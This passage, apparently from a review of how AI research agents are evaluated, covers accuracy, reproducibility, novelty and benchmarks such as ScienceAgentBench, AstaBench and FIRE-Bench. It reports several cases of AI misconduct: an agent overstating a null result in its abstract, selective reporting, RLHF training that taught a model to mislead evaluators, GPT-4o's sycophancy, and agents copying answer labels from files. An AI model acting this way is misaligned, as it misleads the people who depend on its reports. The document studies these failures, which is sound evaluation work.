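# Evaluating whether AI research agents produce accurate, reproducible and novel results

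## What research agents do, and what accurate, reproducible and novel mean

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, using tools such as code and literature search. A language model chooses each step based on the current state of the work, such as opening a paper, writing a script, running it or checking the output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice of the next action as the defining feature and excludes systems in which a person drives every step. Some agents handle one stage of a study, such as proposing hypotheses. Others take a study from question to manuscript, and people often call these AI scientists.

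Automated research is older than language models. In the 2000s a robot named Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, though engineers had fixed its model of the organism and its search space beforehand. The agents of 2026 need much less preparation. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and access to papers and computers, and told them to keep making progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced 22 complete paper drafts, material for 23 more papers and eight proposed laboratory programmes. Checking it all would take one person more than seven months, at three working days per item. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but could not yet say whether the rest contained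 any.

Anyone evaluating so many results has to ask whether each one is true, whether someone else can obtain it again, and whether it is new. A result can meet one of these criteria and fail another, which is easiest to see in a single run.

### One run, from question to paper

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let an agent choose its own question in five consecutive runs and published every run with its records. In the last run, 018, a person only approved the instructions, set a password for the model service and opened a terminal. The instructions included a hint about societal problems that open data could help explain, but did not specify a field.

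In the first hour the agent wrote 17 candidate questions. It dropped the one with the second-highest score, on whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software's model. It sent its top five to a second model acting as critic, which raised 21 points. The agent adopted 14 of them at least in part. It chose to study whether satellite embeddings help to match US wetlands that have similar water regimes, beyond what public data on terrain, surface water and drainage already provide. Satellite embeddings are lists of numbers in which a model condenses a year of satellite images of a place.

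The agent wrote down its plan, ran the experiments on a laptop and finished a draft after nearly twelve hours, 17 minutes before its deadline. A reviewer agent built on a different company's model then spent 73 minutes on the draft and its records. It reran everything, and the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. It also found the most serious fault of the series: the agent had presented an improvement from embeddings as a finding in the abstract, even though shuffled embeddings had done as well as the real ones. The agent had planned the shuffled runs as null controls, to see how large an improvement chance alone would give. It had also written a rule for qualifying the improvement before it saw any results, but did not follow it in the abstract. In the revised paper, the agent conceded that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

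Besides the paper, the run left code, data and logs. The code includes a single command that regenerates every reported number and figure without calling an AI model. The data is provided as download instructions and checksums, which are short fingerprints used to detect altered files. The logs contain the dated plans, a timeline, each exchange with the critic, and a list linking each claim to its evidence. A record of which run, file or source a claim came from is called its provenance. Only the logs made it possible to tell that the abstract broke the agent's own rule.

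Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or step-by-step traces that a reader needs to repeat a run. The form of the record matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had AI auditors look for the wrong claims among 50 from each of three systems. The auditors did best on the paper's own system, which links claims to saved checkpoints. They did worse with the notebooks and transcripts of Kosmos, another research agent, and with the unsorted working folder of a plain coding agent. The system's developers designed the test, so the ranking deserves some caution, but it is plausible that a sorted record is easier to audit. Other tools start from the paper. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces ReAgent, which looks for the code behind an agent's claims and runs it to check whether the paper and code agree.

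### Terms used in testing

A model's harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Run 018 used Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. A test measures the model and harness together. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to two systems that rely on Claude Opus 4.8. One wrote two papers on open problems, and experts rejected both. Human reviewers rated papers by the other, Google's ScientistTwo, on a par with accepted conference papers. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is enough to show that neither result is a good summary of what Opus 4.8 can do.

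A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The simplest kind compares each result with the correct answer, called the ground truth. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) explains why this is difficult for research. The agent may look up or remember a published solution, and a problem nobody has solved may have no answer to compare with.

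Contamination means that the agent has access to the answer, either through its training data or during the test. Blocking the original paper is not enough, because its content may also appear in lecture slides, Reddit posts and transcripts of talks. Using only papers published after the model was trained helps, but the tasks then change from month to month, and scores may rise because the papers got easier. Abram prefers problems that are hard to solve and easy to verify, such as those where the test's author has planted the answer.

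Many research outputs are reports, with no single correct answer to check them against. Graders often assess these with a rubric, a written list of conditions that they mark as met or not met. The grader may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another system's work. The AI Scientist, the system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), includes an AI judge that reviews its papers. AI judges can disagree substantially. When Fujimura gave the five finished papers to two AI judges, one gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10 and the other gave 4.1.

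### Accuracy

A result is accurate if it is true. This applies separately to single statements, such as "the error fell by 4%", and to the conclusion the author draws from them. A statement can be wrong because its number is false, or because the number is real but comes from a different experiment, metric or run (misattribution). Checking statements one by one catches both kinds of error, but not a bad conclusion drawn from true statements.

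The first drafts in Fujimura's series show that reproducible numbers can still support inaccurate claims. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts, but its main objections concerned what those numbers meant. In run 017, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. This is selective reporting, which means running many analyses and presenting only the favourable ones. Run 016 used the same database of farmers' declarations as the ground truth and to audit that truth, so the audit could not reveal a false declaration.

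Mathematics has the same gap, even though its checks are the strictest available. The proof assistant Lean verifies that each step of a proof follows from the last. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a theorem in kinetic theory that Lean accepted. The proof was valid, but a person who inspected the theorem found that it was uninformative, because the class of functions it described contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

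### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Scientists have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. These definitions leave out an intermediate case, robustness, which means getting a consistent result from the same data under other reasonable analysis choices.

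The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives rates for all three in human research. The rates come from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018.

| | Data | Analysis | How published findings fared in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | same | same | 54% of 143 papers reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
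| Robustness | same | another reasonable one | 34% of reanalyses gave the same result, 74% the same conclusion (100 papers) |
| Replicability | new | similar | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

The two robustness figures differ because the test for "the same result" was strict. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, and a result counted as the same only if its effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Most reanalyses that failed to support the original conclusion found no effect or no clear result, and 2% of all reanalyses found the opposite effect.

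Given these numbers, an agent working in these fields whose findings replicated half the time would be doing about as well as the published literature, so expecting all its findings to hold up would set a higher standard than published research meets. Precise reproduction succeeded for 77% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but for only 11% of those where the dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources. The measures were only weakly related, so a good score on one doesn't reliably predict a good score on another.

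The byte-identical rerun of run 018 shows only that the result is reproducible. The reviewer ran the agent's own code, so any mistake in it would have been repeated. Restarting the agent from scratch on the same data would come closer to testing robustness, since the agent would probably make different choices. Replication would need other wetlands or other measurements. A failed replication would not prove the first result false, because the effect may be real but depend on something that differed between the studies.

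### Novelty

Whether a finding is novel depends on what it is compared with. It is new to the agent if nothing the agent read during the run contained it. It is new to the training data if the text the model learned from did not contain it either. It is new to the literature if nobody has published it.

Which of these matters depends on the purpose. The training data matters when testing whether an agent can reason, because a remembered result can look like a discovery, while the literature matters when the goal is to add to science. If an agent proves a theorem that a small journal printed in 1974 and nobody ever digitised, it has shown real ability but contributed nothing new.

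Both kinds of novelty are hard to establish. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and only part of the published literature is open to search. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that "new" can only mean that nobody found the result in the sources they could reach at the time. That judgment may change when another archive opens. Their agents found some of their own results in earlier papers, and those results were set aside. Many developers report no novelty check. Ding and colleagues found some method of verifying novelty in only 38% of the 24 systems they examined.

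### Why conversational ratings measure something else

Well-known rankings of chat models rest on preferences. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. To turn thousands of such votes into a ranking, analysts commonly give each model a score and assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b)))

where a and b are the scores of models A and B. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. The analyst picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences count, since adding 10 to every score changes no probability.

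The fitted difference a - b estimates how often these voters, with these prompts and instructions, choose A over B. Accuracy affects it only to the extent that voters notice errors and care about them.

The estimate can change substantially with the voter. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, compared their research agent with a baseline on 20 topics, using AI judges as voters. Changing only the judge raised their agent's win rate from 17.5% to 45.0%. For a win rate p, the formula gives a - b = ln(p/(1 - p)), which puts their agent 1.55 behind the baseline with the first judge and 0.20 behind with the second. Human preferences also changed in the official evaluation, run by the US standards institute NIST. When asked for an overall judgment, human assessors preferred an agent whose reports covered fewer of the rubric's items than its rival's did. On a second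 batch of topics, with guidelines that directed them to the facts a good report should contain, they preferred the rival. Because the topics and guidelines changed together, the cause of the reversal is unclear.

Citations affect which answers people prefer, but the effect varies between studies. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers chat models with web search, added citation counts to its preference model. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's appeal (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly favoured citations that matched the claims beside them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers liked varied sources but fewer citations overall, and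 marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

A more careful crowd gives a better signal about attribution, but comparing two pieces of text side by side doesn't show whether the code runs, whether a new dataset would give the same result, or whether someone has already published the finding.

Human approval becomes a riskier guide to correctness once developers train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to human judgments, often pairwise votes, and then adjust the language model to increase its reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the version whose reward model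 was built from general chat preferences, training raised approval by 9.4 percentage points and hardly changed correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

Those numbers may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. With full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure) disappeared. It also disappeared when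 they used the newer model with the cut passages, though accuracy stayed near chance, so the short passages may not be the whole explanation. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt the size of the effect in 2024, and their evidence justifies that doubt.

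Better support for the general worry came in 2025. An April update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behavior to several changes acting together, probably including this reward. Test users had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI launched it anyway, then withdrew it within days. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a round of RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

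### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent analyses a public dataset of 80 kidney samples, 40 from patients with a disease and 40 from healthy people. It reports that the disease doubles the expression of one gene, meaning how actively cells use it. The disease does not affect the gene's expression. The laboratory processed all the patient samples in March and all the healthy ones in June with a new lot of reagent, and the change of reagent caused the difference in the measurements. Biologists call this a batch effect.

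The finding is reproducible, because anyone who runs the code gets exactly the same doubling. The individual statements are also accurate, including that average measured expression was twice as high in the patient samples. But the conclusion that the disease caused the doubling is false.

Robustness checks will probably not help. A second analyst can change the statistical test or drop the outliers and still see the doubling. The analyst also cannot correct for the batch, because every patient sample was processed in March and every healthy one in June. On a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts as 1, the measured difference is the disease effect plus the batch effect, and the data determine only that sum. A disease effect of 1 with no batch effect fits the data exactly as well as a batch effect of 1 with no disease effect. An auditor who finds the processing dates in the logs can tell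 that the conclusion does not follow, but needs new data to show that it is false. A second laboratory then mixes samples from patients and healthy people in every processing run and finds no difference, so the result fails to replicate.

Suppose another group published the same doubling eight years ago, under an older name for the gene, and the agent's search missed it. The finding is new compared with what the agent read in this run, but not new to the literature. Whether it is new to the training data is unknown. If the old paper was in there, the agent's finding may have come partly from it.

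A reader might well prefer this report to a more cautious one because it has a clear figure and a confident claim. The finding would also count as correct on a benchmark that uses the old paper as its ground truth. If both papers are based on the same 80 samples, their agreement is no evidence about the disease.

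## Tests of accuracy with a known answer

The most direct way to test an agent's accuracy is to give it a problem whose answer the examiner already knows. Many of these problems come from published research. Others come from simulated worlds whose laws the examiner wrote, or from mathematics, where a program can check a proof even if nobody knew one beforehand.

### From a published analysis to an answer key

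*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks built from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Nine graduate students searched for papers with released code and data. For each task, they picked a piece of code that could run on its own, prepared its data and turned the code into a reference program. They also wrote a short instruction for the agent and a script that checks the result. The agent receives the instruction and a description of the data, sometimes with an expert's notes, and has to write a Python program that does the same job as the reference program.

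The standard for a correct result depends on the task. In one task, the program uses motion sensor data to work out when a person fell asleep and woke up, and the times have to match the reference values closely. In another, it trains a model to predict whether drugs are toxic, and passes if the model has a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a third, it maps the areas that Toronto's fire stations cover. Such a map has no single correct form, so an AI judge compares it with the reference map, and the program passes if the judge gives it a score of at least 60.

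The students began with 110 tasks and dropped four that ran too long or were too hard to set up. Nine specialists reviewed the rest, which led to the removal of three unrepresentative tasks and changes to 41 instructions. The students then ran reference programs for tasks they had not written, and dropped one more task because its program did not reliably give the same result.

In 2024 the best standard agent solved 32.4% of the tasks in *ScienceAgentBench* within three attempts, or 34.3% with the experts' notes. OpenAI's o1-preview, which used far more computation per task, reached 42.2%. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, has paused adding new models. On its *ScienceAgentBench* page, OpenAI's o3 ranks first with 33.3%, from a single run, and the newest models listed date from August 2025. These figures are too old to show how well 2026 agents perform.

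ScienceAgentBench tasks are short; a trained annotator needed about three hours to adapt a program for one. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), produced for the company that develops Kosmos, applied the same idea to whole studies in computational biology. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent starts from a published paper's raw data, 67 GB on average, and must produce 4 to 14 specified outputs, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two conditions. A program compares each output with its counterpart from the published study. The score for a task is the share of outputs that match closely enough to preserve the original scientific interpretation.

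Of the 138 outputs, 56 come straight from the raw data and 38 need three or more stages of analysis. Averaged over 13 models, the first group scored 0.30 and the second 0.24. This drop is surprisingly small, because if each stage succeeded independently 30% of the time, only about 3% of third-stage outputs would pass (0.3³ = 0.027). So either an agent that handles the raw data correctly tends to get the later stages right too, or later outputs can still pass despite small errors in earlier stages.

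GPT-5.6 Sol led Edison Advances' *BixBench3* (2026) with 0.480 when the benchmark came out in August 2026. Gemini 4 Argon now leads the leaderboard with 0.523, from an entry dated October 16, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515. The gap between them is roughly one output in 138, so the order at the top means little. It is clearer that the best models still miss about half of the published outputs, even when the task description specifies which analyses to run.

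### AstaBench

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, combines 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems into one suite. The problems cover searching and summarising literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a whole study. Programs grade five of the benchmarks and AI judges grade the other six.

Two features of the design make scores easier to compare. First, the search tools return only papers from before a fixed date (June 1, 2025 for the paper-finding benchmark), so an agent tested in 2027 will search the same library as one tested in 2025. The cutoff doesn't limit what a model learns in training, however, so a model trained later may already know newer papers. Second, the leaderboard shows the cost of each answer, calculated from a fixed price list. This lets readers see when a developer has spent more to get a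 higher score, for example by running an agent many times and taking the majority answer.

In October 2025 the best agent on the full suite was the institute's own Asta v0, with 53.0%. A simple general-purpose harness called ReAct, running GPT-5, came next with 44.0%. Later results on three of the components look like this:

| Component | How the answers are graded | Agent | Score | Cost per problem | Date |
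|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | hidden tests run the code | RoboPhD | 0.873 | $0.05 | 20 November 2026 |
| PaperFindingBench (literature search) | fixed list for 27% of queries, AI judge for the rest | RoboPhD | 0.501 | $0.23 | 20 November 2026 |
| E2E-Bench-Hard (whole studies) | AI judge with a rubric | Qiushi Engine | 0.816 | $15.21 | September 2026 |

The first two scores were the highest on their leaderboards. They come from *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026), which describes RoboPhD, a program that writes agents, tests them on a benchmark's training examples and keeps improving the best ones. The resulting agents are specialized for that benchmark. Specialization raises the score a lot on literature search, where the best general-purpose harness scores only 0.374, but little on the code problems, where the best one already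 scores 0.849. The literature-search agent relies partly on a strong model to infer the benchmark's hidden criteria for relevance. This helps scientists only to the extent that their own criteria resemble the benchmark's.

In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran their agent, Qiushi Engine, on 40 research tasks about language technology. Each task states a hypothesis, the conditions to compare and the measurements to make, and has a rubric of 8 to 17 required items, such as running a given baseline or testing for statistical significance. An AI judge marks an item as met only if the report, code and output files together support it. Qiushi Engine met 82% of the items, but it met every item in only four tasks.

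If an agent meets each item with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.82 and the average of 12.7 items, that gives about 8%, close to the 10% that Li and colleagues observed. In 2025, the best agents met up to 70% of the items, but none completed more than 5% of the tasks.

Strictly speaking, E2E-Bench-Hard has no answer key. A language model proposed the hypotheses as underexplored directions and experts reviewed them, but the rubric does not record whether they are true. A high score means that the agent did the required work and left evidence of it, but its conclusion could still be wrong. The items Qiushi Engine missed often concerned steps that would expose a lucky result, such as repeated runs and ablations (removing one component at a time to see what it contributes).

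### Rediscovering a published finding

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its methods, whereas BixBench3 tasks prescribe them. They hide a well-documented finding from a paper and test whether the agent reaches it through its own experiments.

To build a task, the researchers have a language model arrange the source paper as a tree, with the overall question at the root, narrower questions below it and single experiments as the leaves. They choose a leaf that corresponds to a main figure or table, and give the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and the measure to use. The agent doesn't see the experimental design, the code or the conclusion, whereas replication tests such as PaperBench give it the paper itself. The 30 main tasks come from conference papers on the behaviour of language models, partly because such experiments are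 cheap to run.

One task concerns how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long context. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

To score the agent's conclusion, a language model splits both it and the published text into single claims. It then decides for each of the agent's claims whether at least one published claim supports it. From the matches it computes

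precision = the agent's correct claims / all the agent's claims

recall = published claims the agent found / all published claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the published text on the U-shape contains four claims: accuracy is high at the start, it is high at the end, it is lowest in the middle, and the pattern holds for every model tested. An agent reports the first three and adds that longer contexts reduce accuracy and that larger models suffer less. Three of its five claims match, so precision is 0.6. It found three of the four published claims, so recall is 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. A cautious agent that reported only the first claim would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, and its F1 would be 0.4. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.63 for the cautious agent and 0.68 for the first, because it doesn't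 penalize a large gap between the two measures as F1 does.

Wang and colleagues compared the automatic scoring with human scoring on a third of the reference cases, and the two agreed fairly well (an F1 of 0.89). The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9. Most of these runs took place in August 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced the models tested.

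The agents' errors are more informative than their average scores. One of the source papers tested whether language models treat patients differently by race. The original method was to remove every racial cue from the clinical notes, add back a single label, and compare the model's predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and inserted race labels into notes that still contained other cues. As in the kidney example, the data could not separate two possible causes, in this case the added label and the remaining cues. None of the agents scored above 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero. Across the benchmark, most errors came from planning the study or drawing the conclusion, and fewer from writing or running code.

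### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

When researchers invent a world to test an AI agent, they know its laws exactly, and no model can have read about them. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five such worlds, built at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, but each follows about five rules that would make no sense on Earth. In each world, an agent named Albert gets between three and six simulated instruments. It proposes hypotheses, chooses and runs an experiment, and repeats the cycle for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory.

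Two AI judges count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check a sample. Each model gets three attempts per world, and only the best one counts. The strongest models in the published results were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both now have successors. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships, while Gemini found two chemistry rules and every causal relationship. Neither found more than three rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models did much better than older ones, which is evidence that language models can do more than recombine laws they have read about.

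In early versions of the test, logs from previous attempts were visible in shared folders, and some agents opened them to look for the rules. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since an old log is useful evidence to anyone trying to solve the problem. But it meant that agents could search for earlier findings instead of experimenting. It also made the comparison between models unfair, because a later run could use what an earlier one had discovered. Rowstron and Chadha now run each attempt in an isolated environment and restrict what the agent can remember.

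The scoring is generous in two ways. It counts the best of three attempts, which hides unreliability. An agent with a 50% chance of finding a rule in any one run will find it at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time. The scoring also doesn't penalise false rules, so an agent that finds three of five rules and invents two more gets the same score as one that finds three and stops. FIRE-Bench's formula would give the first an F1 of 0.60 and the second 0.75. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge the problem and want to penalise false claims in later versions.

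In a companion test, the agent mixes up to 40 compounds in a simulator to make the best possible alloy, and pays for each experiment. Its measurements contain random noise, but the final score depends on the alloy's true quality, so an agent that mistakes a lucky reading for a good alloy loses points. Scoring this way would be hard in a real laboratory, where nobody knows the true value.

### Checking proofs by computer

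A formal mathematical proof can be checked without an answer key. In the proof assistant Lean, theorems and proofs are code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the proof.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published a proof, written only in Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions that describe how prime numbers are distributed. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, three mathematicians then proposed a public project to coordinate the checking, simplify the proof and extract a version that people can read. Lean had already verified the steps, so most of the remaining work was to find out why the theorem is true and what new mathematics the proof contains.

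The kernel checks the formal statement exactly as written, so people still have to confirm that it is the theorem they meant. This involves reading the statement and every definition it relies on, and checking that the proof assumes no extra axioms. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but skipping it is risky. A preprint that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 shows how a mismatch can arise. It concerns how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows with *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations, and the preprint's theorem is that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

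Torres points out that the paper's theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. This does not affect the half of the result about the existence of a fast method, because one without division is enough to prove it. The other half is that no faster method exists. The Lean proof rules out only faster methods without division, and it does not include the further argument needed to rule out those that use it.

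Formal checking also can't detect problems in how the data were collected. Lean could verify every calculation in the kidney study, but it would not reveal that the laboratory changed its reagent in June.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer key taken from a paper inherits any mistakes in that paper, as Koch notes of BixBench3. One precaution is to rerun the original analysis before using it. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HeurekaBench*, drew ten candidate findings from each of 22 single-cell biology papers in *Nature* and *Cell* journals, and kept only those that people could reproduce with the published code. This left 41 findings from 13 papers. The other candidates were not necessarily false, since the pipeline may have failed to find the right code. A rerun also would not catch an error like the batch effect in the kidney study.

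Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, so a correct response to one of those questions loses the point. For an agent that is right half the time, these errors cause about 5% of its apparent failures. For an agent that is right 98% of the time, they cause about 71% and its measured score is 93%. An agent that scored well above 95% on such a test would be suspect, because it would have to be reproducing some of the key's errors.

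Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers. A team at Princeton University moved Claude Opus 4.5 to a better harness and corrected a few grading errors by hand. The score rose so much that the team declared the benchmark solved.

### Contamination

Published answers are available to anyone, including the companies that train models. Chen and colleagues also saw some agents, when asked to train a model and make predictions, open the file with the correct labels and copy them. To prevent this, the team replaced the labels with dummy values. They also deleted five random data points from each test set where possible, so that a program recited from memory gives the wrong output because it loads the original dataset. This doesn't catch an agent that writes new code but remembers which method worked best.

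Panigrahi and colleagues filter out questions that language models can answer without seeing the data. Wang and colleagues looked for contamination afterwards, by comparing scores on papers published before and after each model's training data ended. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 averaged 44.5 for older papers and 23.1 for newer ones, which is consistent with contamination. On hard tasks, however, its average was higher for newer papers, at 31.0 compared with 22.6. Each of these groups contained only five to seven tasks, so the comparison makes very strong contamination unlikely but could easily miss a moderate amount. Invented worlds avoid the problem as long as their rules stay secret, so ARIA does not publish them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are fair. First Proof (2026) uses mathematical problems that have been solved but whose solutions have not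 yet been published.

### Several defensible answers

Competent analysts often choose different methods for the same data and, as in the SCORE reanalyses, sometimes reach different conclusions. An expert who disagrees with a paper is therefore not necessarily wrong, but an answer key accepts only one conclusion. BixBench3 prescribes the methods because a valid alternative could produce different outputs and fail. It therefore measures how well an agent carries out a plan, but not whether the agent would have chosen a good one.

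FIRE-Bench leaves the choice open, but its scoring counts any claim missing from the paper as false. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the claims counted as false by type. Only 4.5 to 10.9% were plausible alternatives, while most contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. This suggests that the scoring rarely penalized good work, but the evidence is limited because claims were labeled "contradictory" if they conflicted with the paper. If the paper is wrong, a correct claim could get that label too.

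HeurekaBench's AI judge gives an answer full marks if it contains all the published facts and contradicts none of them. Anything extra doesn't affect the score, so an agent isn't penalized for reporting a real additional finding or for padding its answer with guesses. Someone would have to check the extra claims one by one to tell these apart, because the answer key doesn't cover them.

### Tasks that models outgrow

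A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once most of them get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, reached that point in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98%. Terminal-Bench's science edition, released as version 0.1, is designed to be updated as agents improve. Scientists keep contributing tasks, and the maintainers retire those that agents have mastered or that turn out to be underspecified.

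Longer tasks postpone the problem but make measurement more expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about one hour. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

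If that continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly seven working weeks by late 2027. Placing a task on that scale requires measuring how long skilled people take to do it, and few will spend seven weeks on a test problem. Human performance is also becoming less useful as an upper limit, since models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and much of that work has no answer key.

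## Checking a report's claims against their evidence

Without an answer key, a grader can still split a report into statements and test them one at a time. Each statement should be narrow enough to be right or wrong on its own. The grader sorts the statements by the evidence required to check them, such as a dataset, a published paper or a log file. A long report contains too many statements to check them all, so the grader usually draws a random sample.

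How a report is split into claims can bias the result. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, recommend fixing the list of claims before any checking starts, so that nobody can swap a difficult claim for an easier one. If a sentence has two readings and only one might be true, they check each as a separate claim. For one ambiguous mathematical claim, their software proved one reading and refuted the other.

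### Kosmos, statement by statement

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature search. It then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to mark 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

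| Kind of statement | What the experts did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | analysed the same data themselves | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | searched the literature themselves | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | judged whether it followed from the reported results | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Experts could also answer "unsure". The developers reviewed those answers, clarified statements that were badly worded or incomplete, and asked for a definite verdict.

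One refuted statement came from a study of mouse brains. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule, and the share of one type of fat. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and rerunning its code might not have revealed the error.

In the same study, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes from the cold. The expert rejected this interpretation because the percentage in untreated mice fell between the other two and because such a small change might not affect the membranes.

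The low score for interpretation is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. The test was also lenient because experts had to assume the results being interpreted were correct, so a sound inference from a false result counted as accurate.

The overall accuracy figure of 79.4% gives a minor detail the same weight as the main conclusion. Kosmos takes about 25 statements to describe each discovery, so about five would be wrong at that rate, and how much they matter depends on which statements they are. The figure also describes an older version of the system. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *How We Built Kosmos* that Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos around an agent that works by writing code, and now calls the earlier version "Legacy Kosmos".

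### Comparing a finding with chance

A correlation can be present in the data, and so pass a statement check, but still be meaningless. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology. For each, it measured how often randomly chosen genes gave at least as strong a result as the genes Kosmos had picked.

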